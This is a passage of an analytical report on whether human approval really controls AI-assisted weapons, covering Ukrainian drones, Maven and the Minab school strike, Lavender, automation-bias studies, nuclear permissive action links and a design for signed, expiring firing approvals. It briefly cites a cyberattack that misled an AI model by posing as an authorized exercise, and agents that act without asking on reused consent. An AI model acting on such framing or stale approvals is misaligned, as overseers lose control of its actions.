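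The head of the ministry's AI centre, Danylo Tsvok, has defended the human role several times. He told AP (2026) in April that the aim was "not about reaching 100% autonomy". In June he said that Ukraine kept to the principle of mandatory human participation in combat decisions, according to the Ukrainian news site prm.ua. In an interview reported in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants an AI-driven army*, he said that a human still makes the final decision and also described guidance that steers drones onto targets under jamming.

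Those statements are consistent if the "final call" is the pilot's choice of target. They are harder to reconcile with what Fedorov told the *New York Times* in late July, shortly after he lost his post. He said Ukraine was testing AI in Russian-occupied Crimea that selects targets independently. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises the interview, adds that nobody has reported any deaths from these attacks. The ministry may exempt tests from its rule, or the rule may cover only attacks on people. Either way, Fedorov knew as minister of tests that went beyond what his ministry's AI chief was describing in public.

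The rule may also change. Officials at the June press event indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

### Is per-shot approval "effectively dead"?

Carey argues that human approval can't be the main safeguard, because it depends on conditions that electronic warfare destroys. He would rather have commanders limit where and when a drone may act alone. His headline is stronger than this argument, since he concedes that people can still approve attacks in calmer places and that nobody can jam the link to a fibre-optic drone, which trails a thin cable back to its pilot.

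He also claims that a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions is "worse than none at all", because hurried approval amounts to "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". This is a fair objection to approvals given in a second or two by someone who can't check them, but it doesn't apply to an FPV pilot who has watched a truck for a minute before locking onto it. That pilot chose the target even if the link failed afterwards, and the drone would be more dangerous to bystanders if no person had chosen it.

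Fibre-optic drones let pilots stay in control until impact even where jamming makes radio useless, and Russia and Ukraine both fly them in large numbers. The cable limits range and can snag, so developers still want alternatives. Fibre-optic drones also don't ease the shortage of pilots.

Hardware limits have also preserved the human role. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, told the Kyiv Independent that software working from cheap analog cameras could tell a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or a soldier from a civilian. An officer in the drone forces said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* (spring 2026) that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots spotted. A better camera and computer would help, but an attack drone can cost as little as $400, and adding a board for a few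 hundred dollars might nearly double that.

Some developers don't want full autonomy. Andriy Chulyk, co-founder of the guidance company Sine Engineering, told the Kyiv Independent that his firm was not pursuing it. He said Tesla had spent ten years and enormous sums on self-driving cars without making one that people could be sure of. Some soldiers worry about friendly fire. These are mostly doubts about reliability, so they will weaken as the software improves. A National Guard drone developer who goes by "Walrus" told Euromaidan Press that both sides were already capable of full autonomy but did not use it widely. He expected adoption to increase within 18 months.

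Doubts about the risk to civilians may last longer. The Kyiv Independent saw no chance that Ukraine would soon let its long-range drones choose their own targets, because the drones spend so much time over Russian cities. Fedorov's account of the Crimea tests makes that prediction seem too confident, although Ukraine may have confined the tests to military areas.

### Britain's two positions

Carey found the same tension in Britain. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, argued in 2026 that there "must be a human in the loop" but also that it must be possible to "take the human out of the loop when required". According to News Times' *UK needs autonomous killer weapons* (2026), his reason was that Britain's adversaries wouldn't care about keeping a human in the loop.

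These statements contradict each other unless "must" means "normally", in which case human approval is a default that somebody has the authority to switch off. Carns's wording leaves open who that would be and what would count as "required". British policy is compatible with such a default, since it requires only "context appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022). Barrientos reports in *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention* that the government still says it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons. But if the approval requirement can be switched off, the weapon has to be able to work without approval.

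Some evidence now supports Carns's view of adversaries. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Kramer (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that the operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station, where it selected its own target, most likely propane tanks. The drone had no antenna, and it carried a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian investigators said its code showed which objects the drone had been trained to attack.

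The investigators work for one side in the war, and the computers that the *Times* photographed came from two other drones. A camera and a computer could also be used only for navigation, so the evidence of autonomous targeting rests mostly on the code. If the investigators read it correctly, a person chose the place and the machine chose the object. People would then have had more choice than in Kokhanovskyy's account, where they chose only an area to search.

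### Repealed, bypassed or redefined?

Ukraine has not repealed its approval requirement. What has happened to it varies from case to case.

| Case | What people chose | What the machine chose | Effect on Ukraine's requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | The target, at lock-on | The path to it | Redefined, as approval can end well before impact |
| One-click interceptor | The target | The path and final aim | Kept, with very little left for the person to do |
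| "Terminator mode" test, 2024 | The area | Every target | Bypassed, if the account is true |
| Crimea tests, 2026 | Unclear | The target | Bypassed or formally exempted |

Redefinition is by far the most common. Pilots used to watch an attack until impact, but many now approve a target and then lose contact. Armies have treated guided missiles this way for decades, so it is a reasonable reading of "human in the loop". But the official wording, "mandatory human participation", could allow much more. A commander who sends ten drones to kill everything in an area has participated in a combat decision, so the wording could cover even the 2024 test, which would violate a rule that a person must select each target.

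The latest reports show terminal guidance spreading. An analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment said in August that drones increasingly finished their missions after losing contact with the operator (24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026)). On 29 October, NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reported that dozens of Ukrainian units were using the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which it calls an autonomous drone. Azhnyuk's companies make it, and their best-known product is last-mile guidance, so "autonomous" probably doesn't mean the drone picks its own targets.

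The Bumblebee, a drone from former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, is harder to classify. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), published on 7 October, reports that soldiers of the Khartiia brigade described using it in March. Its software picks out a particular target from a stored database, locks on and guides the drone to it, with or without a pilot. This could mean that the drone selects targets alone, or only that it finishes an attack alone. No public evidence from the autumn appears to show that Ukrainian units routinely let drones choose which people to kill.

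Such evidence might be slow to appear. The 2024 test apparently required only a drone company and a cooperative military unit, and the public learned of it two years later because the manufacturer talked to a journalist. Mako points out that drones without a data link may leave no video or operator logs, so investigators who suspected that nobody had approved a strike would have little to examine.

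## Can a human approve every strike and still not decide?

A Ukrainian drone pilot who approves a target has usually been watching it. An officer approving air strikes from a command post more often reads a file that other people and software have assembled. That approval protects someone only if the officer can recognise a bad target and would refuse it.

An officer who approves every strike may lack the time or information to check each target, or may have stopped checking because of automation bias. Superiors may also want targets faster than anyone can check them. The American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, may have involved all of these problems, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

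### Maven and the first day in Iran

The Maven Smart System is a targeting platform made by Palantir, an American data-analysis company. It searches data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports for possible targets, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a Palantir video, as reported by KTVZ, that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. With Maven, they can send a detection straight into a workflow for commanders to consider.

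Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven cuts hours or days of work to minutes and can help staff rank targets. Maven also uses the language model Claude to draft a legal justification for each strike, according to Air Force Times. An officer may therefore receive a target with its priority and legal justification already attached, so that refusing takes more work than approving.

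Maven doesn't fire weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, has said that humans make the final decisions to strike, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the "kill chain" and AI controlling it. If Cooper is right, a human was in the loop throughout the Iran campaign, and AI supported the kill chain without controlling it. But Deptula's distinction concerns only who gives the order, and a person can order a strike without exercising any judgment.

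American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Just Security, 2026) attributes the 1,000 targets to the United States alone and reports that this was ten times what the military could process before Maven. The pace was deliberate. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "we absolutely have to stay ahead" and listed targeting cycles among the uses of AI, according to *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026).

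### How much time do 1,000 approvals a day leave?

One reviewer who approved 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have an average of 86.4 seconds for each. If *k* reviewers split those targets evenly, each target would get an average of 86.4 × *k* seconds.

| Reviewers on duty at any moment | Time per target at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes |
| 5 | 7.2 minutes |
| 10 | 14.4 minutes |
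| 42 | 1 hour |

Keeping 42 reviewers on duty around the clock takes 126 people in eight-hour shifts. A large command could probably find them, so the arithmetic doesn't rule out careful review. It is unclear how many people reviewed targets on 28 February.

The calculation also assumes that all the reviewing happens on the day of the strike. A former senior defense official, quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, said that specialists designate buildings as targets years ahead, with layers of oversight. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so their staffs could have rechecked much of the first day's list beforehand. They had less chance to recheck targets once the war began and new ones kept arriving. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to the Arms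 Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. On average, a single reviewer would have had 4.2 minutes per target, about three times as long as on the first day.

Adding reviewers who work in parallel gives each of them more time per target. A commander can also have several reviewers check the same target in sequence, but this uses up the time gained. With *k* reviewers and *m* separate approvals per target, each approval gets 86.4 × *k*/*m* seconds. Ten reviewers have 7.2 minutes per approval if each target needs two approvals, compared with 14.4 minutes if it needs only one.

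How much a second reviewer helps depends on what information they have. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of error half the time. Three reviewers with independent information would all miss it only one time in eight. But if all three read the same out-of-date file, and nothing in it looks wrong, they will all miss the error however long they have. Requiring more signatures might even make each reviewer less careful, because each can assume somebody else has checked.

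### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor counts 156 civilians killed, including 120 children, while the monitoring group Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead and Iranian state media reported 182.

The school was on the same block as a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Its building had belonged to the base until it was walled off and converted between 2013 and 2016. The same former official said that a target in the database isn't necessarily reviewed again until commanders consider a strike. In this case, that left about ten years or more in which the file could become inaccurate.

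In March, sources briefed on a preliminary inquiry told CNN that US Central Command had created the coordinates for the strike from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data (KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). The *Los Angeles Times* found that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and written a note. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, those planning the strike missed the note because the relevant systems didn't exchange data. In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. In a later CNN story carried by KEYT, two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

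The commanders apparently couldn't have known about the school because the note was missing, but the bypassed warnings suggest that they had reason to check. Both could be true if the warnings indicated only that the data were old and the note described what had changed. The warnings are stronger evidence against approval as a safeguard, because a reviewer can't be expected to guess that a building has become a school, but rechecking a file marked out of date is a basic part of the job.

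Officials have mostly blamed people. They told The New York Times (2026) that the error was probably a common human mistake in wartime and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Semafor's sources agreed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September article *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. However, O'Connor's summary of press reports citing US officials lists over-reliance on AI alongside the old intelligence and the ignored warnings. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* says that planners may not have used Maven's Claude-powered tools for this strike.

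The evidence for human error is stronger, since nothing public shows that an algorithm mistook the school for a military building. But the technology may still have contributed. If Maven let a command process ten times as many targets, and the number of people who could recheck old files did not grow to match, rechecking would have been an obvious step to skip. The "expediency" in CNN's account fits this explanation, but it also fits an ordinary rush at the start of a war, which could have happened without Maven.

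The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows the United States failed to take all feasible precautions. Its ability to choose the start date supports this argument, because an attacker that can wait a week can usually get a new satellite photograph.

### What the Pentagon has not released

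The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November. Officials say a general from outside Central Command took over the inquiry. According to the CNN report in Egypt Independent, lawmakers say that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since. An Associated Press investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit.

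The unanswered questions include who approved the target, how long that person spent on it, and whether the warning about old data appeared on their screen. Without those answers, it is hard to know whether the reviewer lacked time, had time but lacked information, or had both and approved the target anyway.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September. Oliverio reported that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The witness list in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) has people from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university, but nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir. The hearing was therefore badly placed to establish what happened at Minab. One witness, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment,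 later told *Newsweek* that operators' time to review targets was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow. That is plausible, but the military has not published how long operators spend on reviews.

### Patriot crews in 2003

The 2003 invasion of Iraq provides better evidence about trust in automation because official bodies published their findings. US Army crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, first a British Tornado and then a US Navy F/A-18, killing the Tornado's two crew and the F/A-18's pilot.

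Britain's Ministry of Defence inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, published in 2004, found that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. Their battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of what else was in the sky. The decision to fire was theirs, but they had little information with which to contradict the computer.

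In the F/A-18 case, by contrast, former Pentagon official Paul Scharre recounts in his book *Army of None* that the battery was in automatic mode. The officer in charge ordered the crew to ready the launchers, without intending to fire, and the system fired.

In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but the Patriots in Iraq faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified only one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. A crew that believed every alarm would then have been wrong nearly a third of the time.

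The board recommended more operator involvement and control. That would require new software, displays and training, which is a much larger change than adding a button for a person to press.

### Brief checks of Israeli target lists

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. The magazine reported that Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspects early in the war. According to Responsible Statecraft's summary, the officers claimed that personnel accepted a false-positive rate of about 10 percent and deliberately struck suspects at home with unguided bombs. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

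If 10 percent of 37,000 people were wrongly marked, that is 3,700 people. Checking that a target is male would catch the error if a woman was using a suspect's phone, but not if the target was a male police officer or a man who shared a militant's name, and *+972* reported errors of both these kinds.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and army directives.

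The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the reply describes what analysts are required to do and the officers described what they did. The officers were anonymous and few, and their practice may not have been typical of the whole army or war. But their account is specific, and the army could rebut it with records of review times and refusals.

### Experiments on deferring to a machine

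Experiments can test deference directly because the researchers know when the machine is wrong. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran two simulations of drone strikes, with 135 and 423 participants. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to say whether one of them had been an enemy or a civilian and whether to fire a missile at it. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could then change their answers.

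The robot gave random advice, and the researchers had told participants that it could be wrong. Participants still reversed their decisions in most cases when the robot disagreed with them. Their initial decisions were right about 70 percent of the time, and their final decisions about half the time. In the second experiment, participants trusted the most humanlike robot somewhat more than the least humanlike one.

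This is a large effect, but the experiment's design encouraged deference. Participants could not look at the image again, so the robot's opinion was the only new information they had. It is reasonable to change an uncertain answer when an apparently competent partner disagrees. An officer with access to current imagery could check it before deciding, though 86 seconds might not be enough time to do so.

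In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, also from 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied who defers most to AI. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered some of them a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to relying on it. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make operators trust the software more than they should. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers measured what people already knew about AI instead of teaching some of them more.

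Neither experiment tested soldiers working under orders, with lives at stake and a queue of targets. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that tests of the AI models reveal little about over-reliance in hurried, hierarchical settings such as a military command. Some officers will be more careful than the volunteers because they know that people may die. But an officer who refuses a target may have to justify the delay to a superior, which no volunteer had to do.

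### Human-only targeting also kills the wrong people

People made terrible targeting mistakes before Maven. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. O'Connor notes that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. More trust in the computer would have helped, because the ship's Aegis system had recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

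Later cases include an American strike on a Syrian dam that was on a no-strike list and a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul. International Crisis Group cites press investigations of both. Human analysts also make mistakes when they only have to recognise an object. According to Just Security, analysts in early tests of Maven identified tanks correctly 84 percent of the time, while the software was right 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent in snow. The software has probably improved since then. If it becomes clearly better than analysts, letting them overrule it could lead to more deaths.

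This is a good argument against treating human approval as protection in itself, but a weaker one for removing the person, because software can repeat human mistakes. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told *Newsweek* that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He warned that AI that simply copies current military tasks can make such errors faster.

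Software could also check the assumptions about a target. Semafor points out that reviewers at Minab would have had little reason to doubt the target without comparing current satellite photographs with older ones. A program could make that comparison for every building on a list and hold back any building that had changed. Lewis says militaries don't get features like this because they rarely ask for them.

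### What records would show that approval is real?

Refusal rates are more informative than a log of approvals, but only alongside an independent estimate of how many proposed targets were wrong. Suppose an audit finds that 10 of every 100 proposed targets are wrong, and the reviewers refuse only one. Even if that refusal was correct, they approved nine wrong targets out of 99. A refusal rate of 1 percent would be reassuring only if very few of the proposed targets were wrong.

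Commanders could measure this more directly by planting known errors in a training exercise, such as a target file for a building that has become a clinic, and using the share that reviewers catch to estimate how well they check. Running the exercise at 100 targets a day and again at 1,000 would show how much the pace affects that share. Reviewers could also record their own judgement before seeing the software's recommendation. Commanders could then count how often reviewers changed their judgement to match the software's, and how often they were right to.

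An average review time can hide rushed reviews, so the shortest times and the times during the busiest hours are more useful. The record should also show the date of the newest image the reviewer opened, any warning on the file, and who overrode the warning and why. These entries might have resolved most of the open questions about Minab within days.

A minimum review time is easier to write into a rule but would do much less. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a default minimum of five seconds for lethal decisions on people or platforms. The minimum would not apply to systems that shoot down incoming projectiles, and commanders could waive it for operational need. It might help where a weapon would otherwise fire almost instantly, but it is far too short for a target list. One reviewer spending five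 seconds on each target could approve 17,280 in a day, more targets than the White House counted in 38 days of war.

Current records seem far from adequate for checking whether reviewers refuse targets proposed by software less often than those proposed by people. After reports that AI-enabled strikes had killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the US defense department said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. If the department can't tell which strikes involved AI, it can't compare the refusal rates.

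## Which technical locks make human approval hard to remove?

Records of approvals can reveal careless targeting only after a strike. A technical lock works beforehand by preventing the weapon from firing until someone approves. This can make approval much harder to skip, though it can't make the person approving think. Governments have used such locks longest on nuclear weapons.

### Why Kennedy ordered locks

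By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with several NATO allies but kept legal possession of them. Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons, inspected the bases late that year. Chet Holifield, who chaired the committee in 1962, said they had found "just a token custody" on the American side. According to the record of a closed committee hearing (1962), Holifield worried about sabotage and about a "Colonel's Revolt" in which someone seized the weapons. President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to allies until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive.

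In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (6 June 1962), Kennedy ordered the purchase of locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American troops. The locks became known as permissive action links (PALs), and they prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code held by higher authority.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four things a lock might do. It could stop a lone psychotic, satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control, keep American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis or battle, or make a stolen weapon useless. Wiesner thought existing safeguards already gave some protection against a lone psychotic. Making stolen weapons useless would take more research, because the weapon would have to destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

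The first equipment was fairly crude. Larger missiles and most bombs would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. On some bombs, a combination lock would cover a socket, and the bomb would not work until someone put an arming plug into the socket. Troops would store the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no lock for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for front-line infantry. The programme was to cost about $23 million and finish by August 1964.

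### How the parts work together

A code alone gives little protection against a thief with plenty of time. A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible codes, and trying one every ten seconds would take less than 28 hours. Later PALs therefore disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes. If the limit were five, a thief guessing at random would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a four-digit code and a 1 in 200,000 chance of finding a six-digit one.

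A thief could also wire around the lock, so designers buried it deep inside the weapon. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, describes sensors that can detect tampering and disable critical parts. It also describes storing some components separately until an authenticated order arrives. The manual presents these measures only as ways to "prevent or delay" unauthorized use, but even a delay gives guards time to recover the weapon.

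Two-person control protects against an insider who has a legitimate reason to be near the weapon. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference site, arming a weapon takes two different codes entered at nearly the same time, so no one who knows only one code can arm it alone. The Department of Defense also bars people from two-person teams that can reach a weapon if they have "Sigma 14" access, which covers information about how someone might defeat a weapon's controls.

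Two-person control can fail in simple ways. Launching a Minuteman missile required turning two keys, several metres apart, within a few seconds of each other. In *When your security is too secure*, Steven Bellovin (2025), a computer scientist who has studied PALs, writes that launch officers learned to do this alone by tying a spoon to one key and pulling it with a string while turning the other. He is relying on what he has read, so his claim that every officer worked this out may be exaggerated. But the trick is plausible, and it shows that both keys could be turned together without two people agreeing to launch.

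### What the generals objected to

General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted that locks were useful where foreigners could reach the weapons. He was more worried about locks on weapons held only by Americans. He told the joint committee in September 1962 that communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous", and that a destroyed headquarters could leave American troops with weapons that didn't work, "disarmed in effect". His fear looked reasonable, because the committee had found one base relying on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris. Holifield had similar doubts about locking weapons on American ships.

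Bellovin thinks much of the resistance was political. Senior generals regarded Kennedy as young, inexperienced and too liberal, and they took the order as a sign that he distrusted them.

Wiesner had already proposed a way around the communications problem. Any level of command could hold the codes, including the American officer guarding the weapon. In an emergency, headquarters could release the number to the field and "revert to the state of readiness and control that exists today". This made the locks easier for the military to accept, but a weapon could then have a working PAL without being under the effective control of higher command.

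### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

The best-known example involves US Minuteman missiles in silos. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that officials postponed a decision on locks for the missiles until a feasibility report was ready. In 2004 Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, alleged that the Air Force had eventually installed locks but set the code to eight zeros because it worried more about delaying a launch than about an unauthorized one.

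The Air Force denied this, telling Congress that an eight-zero code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) responded by citing the Air Force's own manuals. In the 1973 version, the code dials were normally set to 00000000. The launch checklist had no step for entering anything else, and a crew member just turned a switch 45 degrees. The 1978 version added a step for entering an unlock code. Blair also quotes an official history of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. According to that history, the command set out in 1977 to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the code from the centre and sending it with the launch order.

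Blair's evidence is much stronger than the denial. If eight zeros was a neutral dial position and not a code, as the Air Force might argue, then the crews needed no code at all. The official history also makes the exact digits less important, because even a random number would have done little to stop the crew if the code was in the launch centre. With the dials at zero, launching a missile still involved two keys, locked safes and verified orders, according to HuffPost.

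Bellovin credits Blair's complaint to Congress for the arrival of real codes. Blair himself attributed them to the command's wish to save money by using fewer crews, and the official history supports him. With fewer crews, each would be on duty more often and one member would need to sleep. The command therefore had to relax the rule that two people must watch each other, and it needed a technical lock on the crews to compensate.

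### Britain does without codes

Britain reached the opposite conclusion about its Trident missile submarines, which have no PALs, physical or electronic. In *United Kingdom* (2019), John Gower, a retired rear admiral who worked on British nuclear policy, traces this to the country's "last resort" plan. The prime minister writes each submarine captain a letter to open if an attack has destroyed the government. A code kept in London might be lost in the same attack, so each submarine carries everything it needs to launch.

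Britain relies instead on procedure, with two people handling a launch order at every stage. Aboard the submarine, two officers other than the captain authenticate the order, and the crew decodes it with two separate sets of cryptography. In AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007), the defence ministry calls PAL-type safeguards "not relevant" because key members of a crew of 150 must work together to launch. UK Defence Journal's *Britain has full operational control over Trident* confirms that the missiles still have no PAL-type codes.

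A large crew is an obstacle because a rogue captain would have to deceive or persuade many people, but this is not much help for a gun turret with one operator. Unlike a code, which can only block unauthorized launches, a person can also refuse an authorized one. Robert Forsyth, a former second-in-command of a British Polaris submarine, commented beneath Gower's essay that he and his fellow commander had agreed not to fire unless Britain was under attack. Gower replied that this was insubordination.

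### Locks for guns, drones and police robots

In September 2026, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI mandate* called for "hardcoding human control". Engineers could do that in several ways, some much harder to undo than others.

The simplest lock is to build the robot without the ability to attack on its own. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, distinguishes what a machine can do from what its owner permits it to do. A police bomb-disposal robot can't attack on its own, whatever its owner permits. But cheap parts, such as the small computer in the drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia, have made this ability easier to add. This lock also doesn't stop officers from arming a robot that they steer themselves, as Dallas police did.

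When a machine needs a computer to find targets and aim, designers can still keep that computer separate from the trigger, as the Army promised to do with its ATLAS turret. In a second design, a small separate controller sits between the computer and the firing circuit and passes on a fire command only when it has a valid approval. Burak Oktenli, a researcher on autonomous systems, recommends this separation in a June 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute. He cites a 2025 cyberattack in which the attackers misled an AI model by presenting its task as part of an authorized exercise. An attacker who can mislead the model may also get it to bypass its own safeguards, but a separate controller doesn't process the attacker's messages. Oktenli also recommends making the machine pause before a serious action and abort if approval doesn't arrive in time.

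The controller runs software too, so its designers have to stop people from replacing that software, which they can do with digital signatures. The manufacturer holds a private key that produces a signature for each software release, and the machine holds a public key that can check signatures but not produce them. When the machine starts, a small program fixed permanently in its chip checks the main program before running it. Changing even one character of the main program makes the signature invalid, and the machine won't start.

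Signing software doesn't prevent a switch to automatic mode if the signed program includes one, because choosing that mode changes only a setting and leaves the signature valid. To prevent the switch, designers have to remove the mode or include the settings in what they sign. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) goes further, proposing to register each military system with the exact state of its AI model so that a weapons review would apply only to that version. The paper leaves lethal weapons to a later paper, but its proposal would make it difficult to review one model and deploy another.

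### Approvals that expire

People can digitally sign approvals as well as software. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), an early proposal, called for coded keys, each tied to one specific target until the weapon had neutralized it or the attack was aborted. But the weapon appears to generate the keys itself, in which case a key doesn't prove that any person approved the attack. One of the proposal's rules also lets a weapon attack after learning from observation that a target is hostile.

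Tying approval to one target matters because broad approvals accumulate. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) studied this in AI agents that run commands on a computer and ask the user for permission. Let *M* be the rule that decides whether to ask, *G*ₕ the approvals in force after *h* tasks, and *a* an action for which a new system would have asked. The measure is the probability that the system now goes ahead without asking:

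Pr[ *M*(*G*ₕ, *a*) = allow | *M*(*G*₀, *a*) ≠ allow ]

The results depended on how broadly each system reused old approvals and how closely new actions resembled earlier ones. This number can rise without anyone loosening a rule. These were software tasks, not attacks, but an army that let gunners approve "trucks like this one" for the rest of the day would have the same problem. An approval that expires after one use avoids it.

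### A shot that needs two signatures

Suppose a tracked robot carries a machine gun and has a separate firing controller. Its operator, the platoon leader and the company commander each hold a private key, and the controller requires signatures from any two of them. In normal use, a shot goes like this:

1. The aiming computer finds a truck, labels it track 41 and sends a picture. The controller adds a number that it will accept only once.
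2. The operator and the platoon leader look at the picture. Each signs a message naming this robot, track 41, the direction of the truck, the one-time number and an expiry time 30 seconds away.
3. The controller checks both signatures, the time and the number, and uses its own sensor to confirm that the gun points in the approved direction.
4. It closes the firing circuit for one burst and cancels the number. Another burst needs two new signatures.

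Requiring signatures from two of three holders can be both safer and more dependable than relying on a single holder. If each holder is available 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, at least two are available 97 percent of the time. With only two holders who must both sign, that falls to 81 percent. If an enemy has a 5 percent chance of stealing any given key, the chance of stealing at least two of the three is about 0.7 percent. These figures assume that holders become unavailable and keys are stolen independently, but one jammer can cut off all three holders, and one raid on a command post might capture several keys.

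If the link drops when only the operator's signature has arrived, the controller waits until the 30 seconds are up and the gun doesn't fire. If the link drops just after both signatures arrive, 12 seconds after the clock started, the gun can still fire at track 41 for 18 more seconds, and nobody can cancel the approval. The expiry time therefore limits how long the robot can act on an approval that its commanders may regret. If the truck disappears behind trees and the computer picks up a different one, the new truck should get a new track number, which the old approval won't cover. This works only if the software can detect that it has lost the original truck.

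If the operator selects "automatic" on the screen and the aiming computer orders a shot by itself, the controller blocks the shot because it has no automatic mode. If a technician loads altered software onto the controller, the software fails the signature check and doesn't start. The technician could still open the housing and run a wire around the controller, but that takes time and tools, and it would break any seals.

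Two easier ways around the approval requirement remain. Whoever signs the controller's software could issue an update that removes the approval check, and the robot would accept it as genuine. Or a platoon leader who didn't want to be woken for approvals could give the operator a second key. The controller would still receive two valid signatures for every shot, but the operator would supply both. As with the Minuteman code, the key would be in the same room as the person it was meant to restrain.

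The signatures also prove only who approved, not that the picture they saw was accurate. A compromised aiming computer could show them a truck while aiming at a house beside it. Checking the gun's direction separately reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

### Losing permission at once, regaining it slowly

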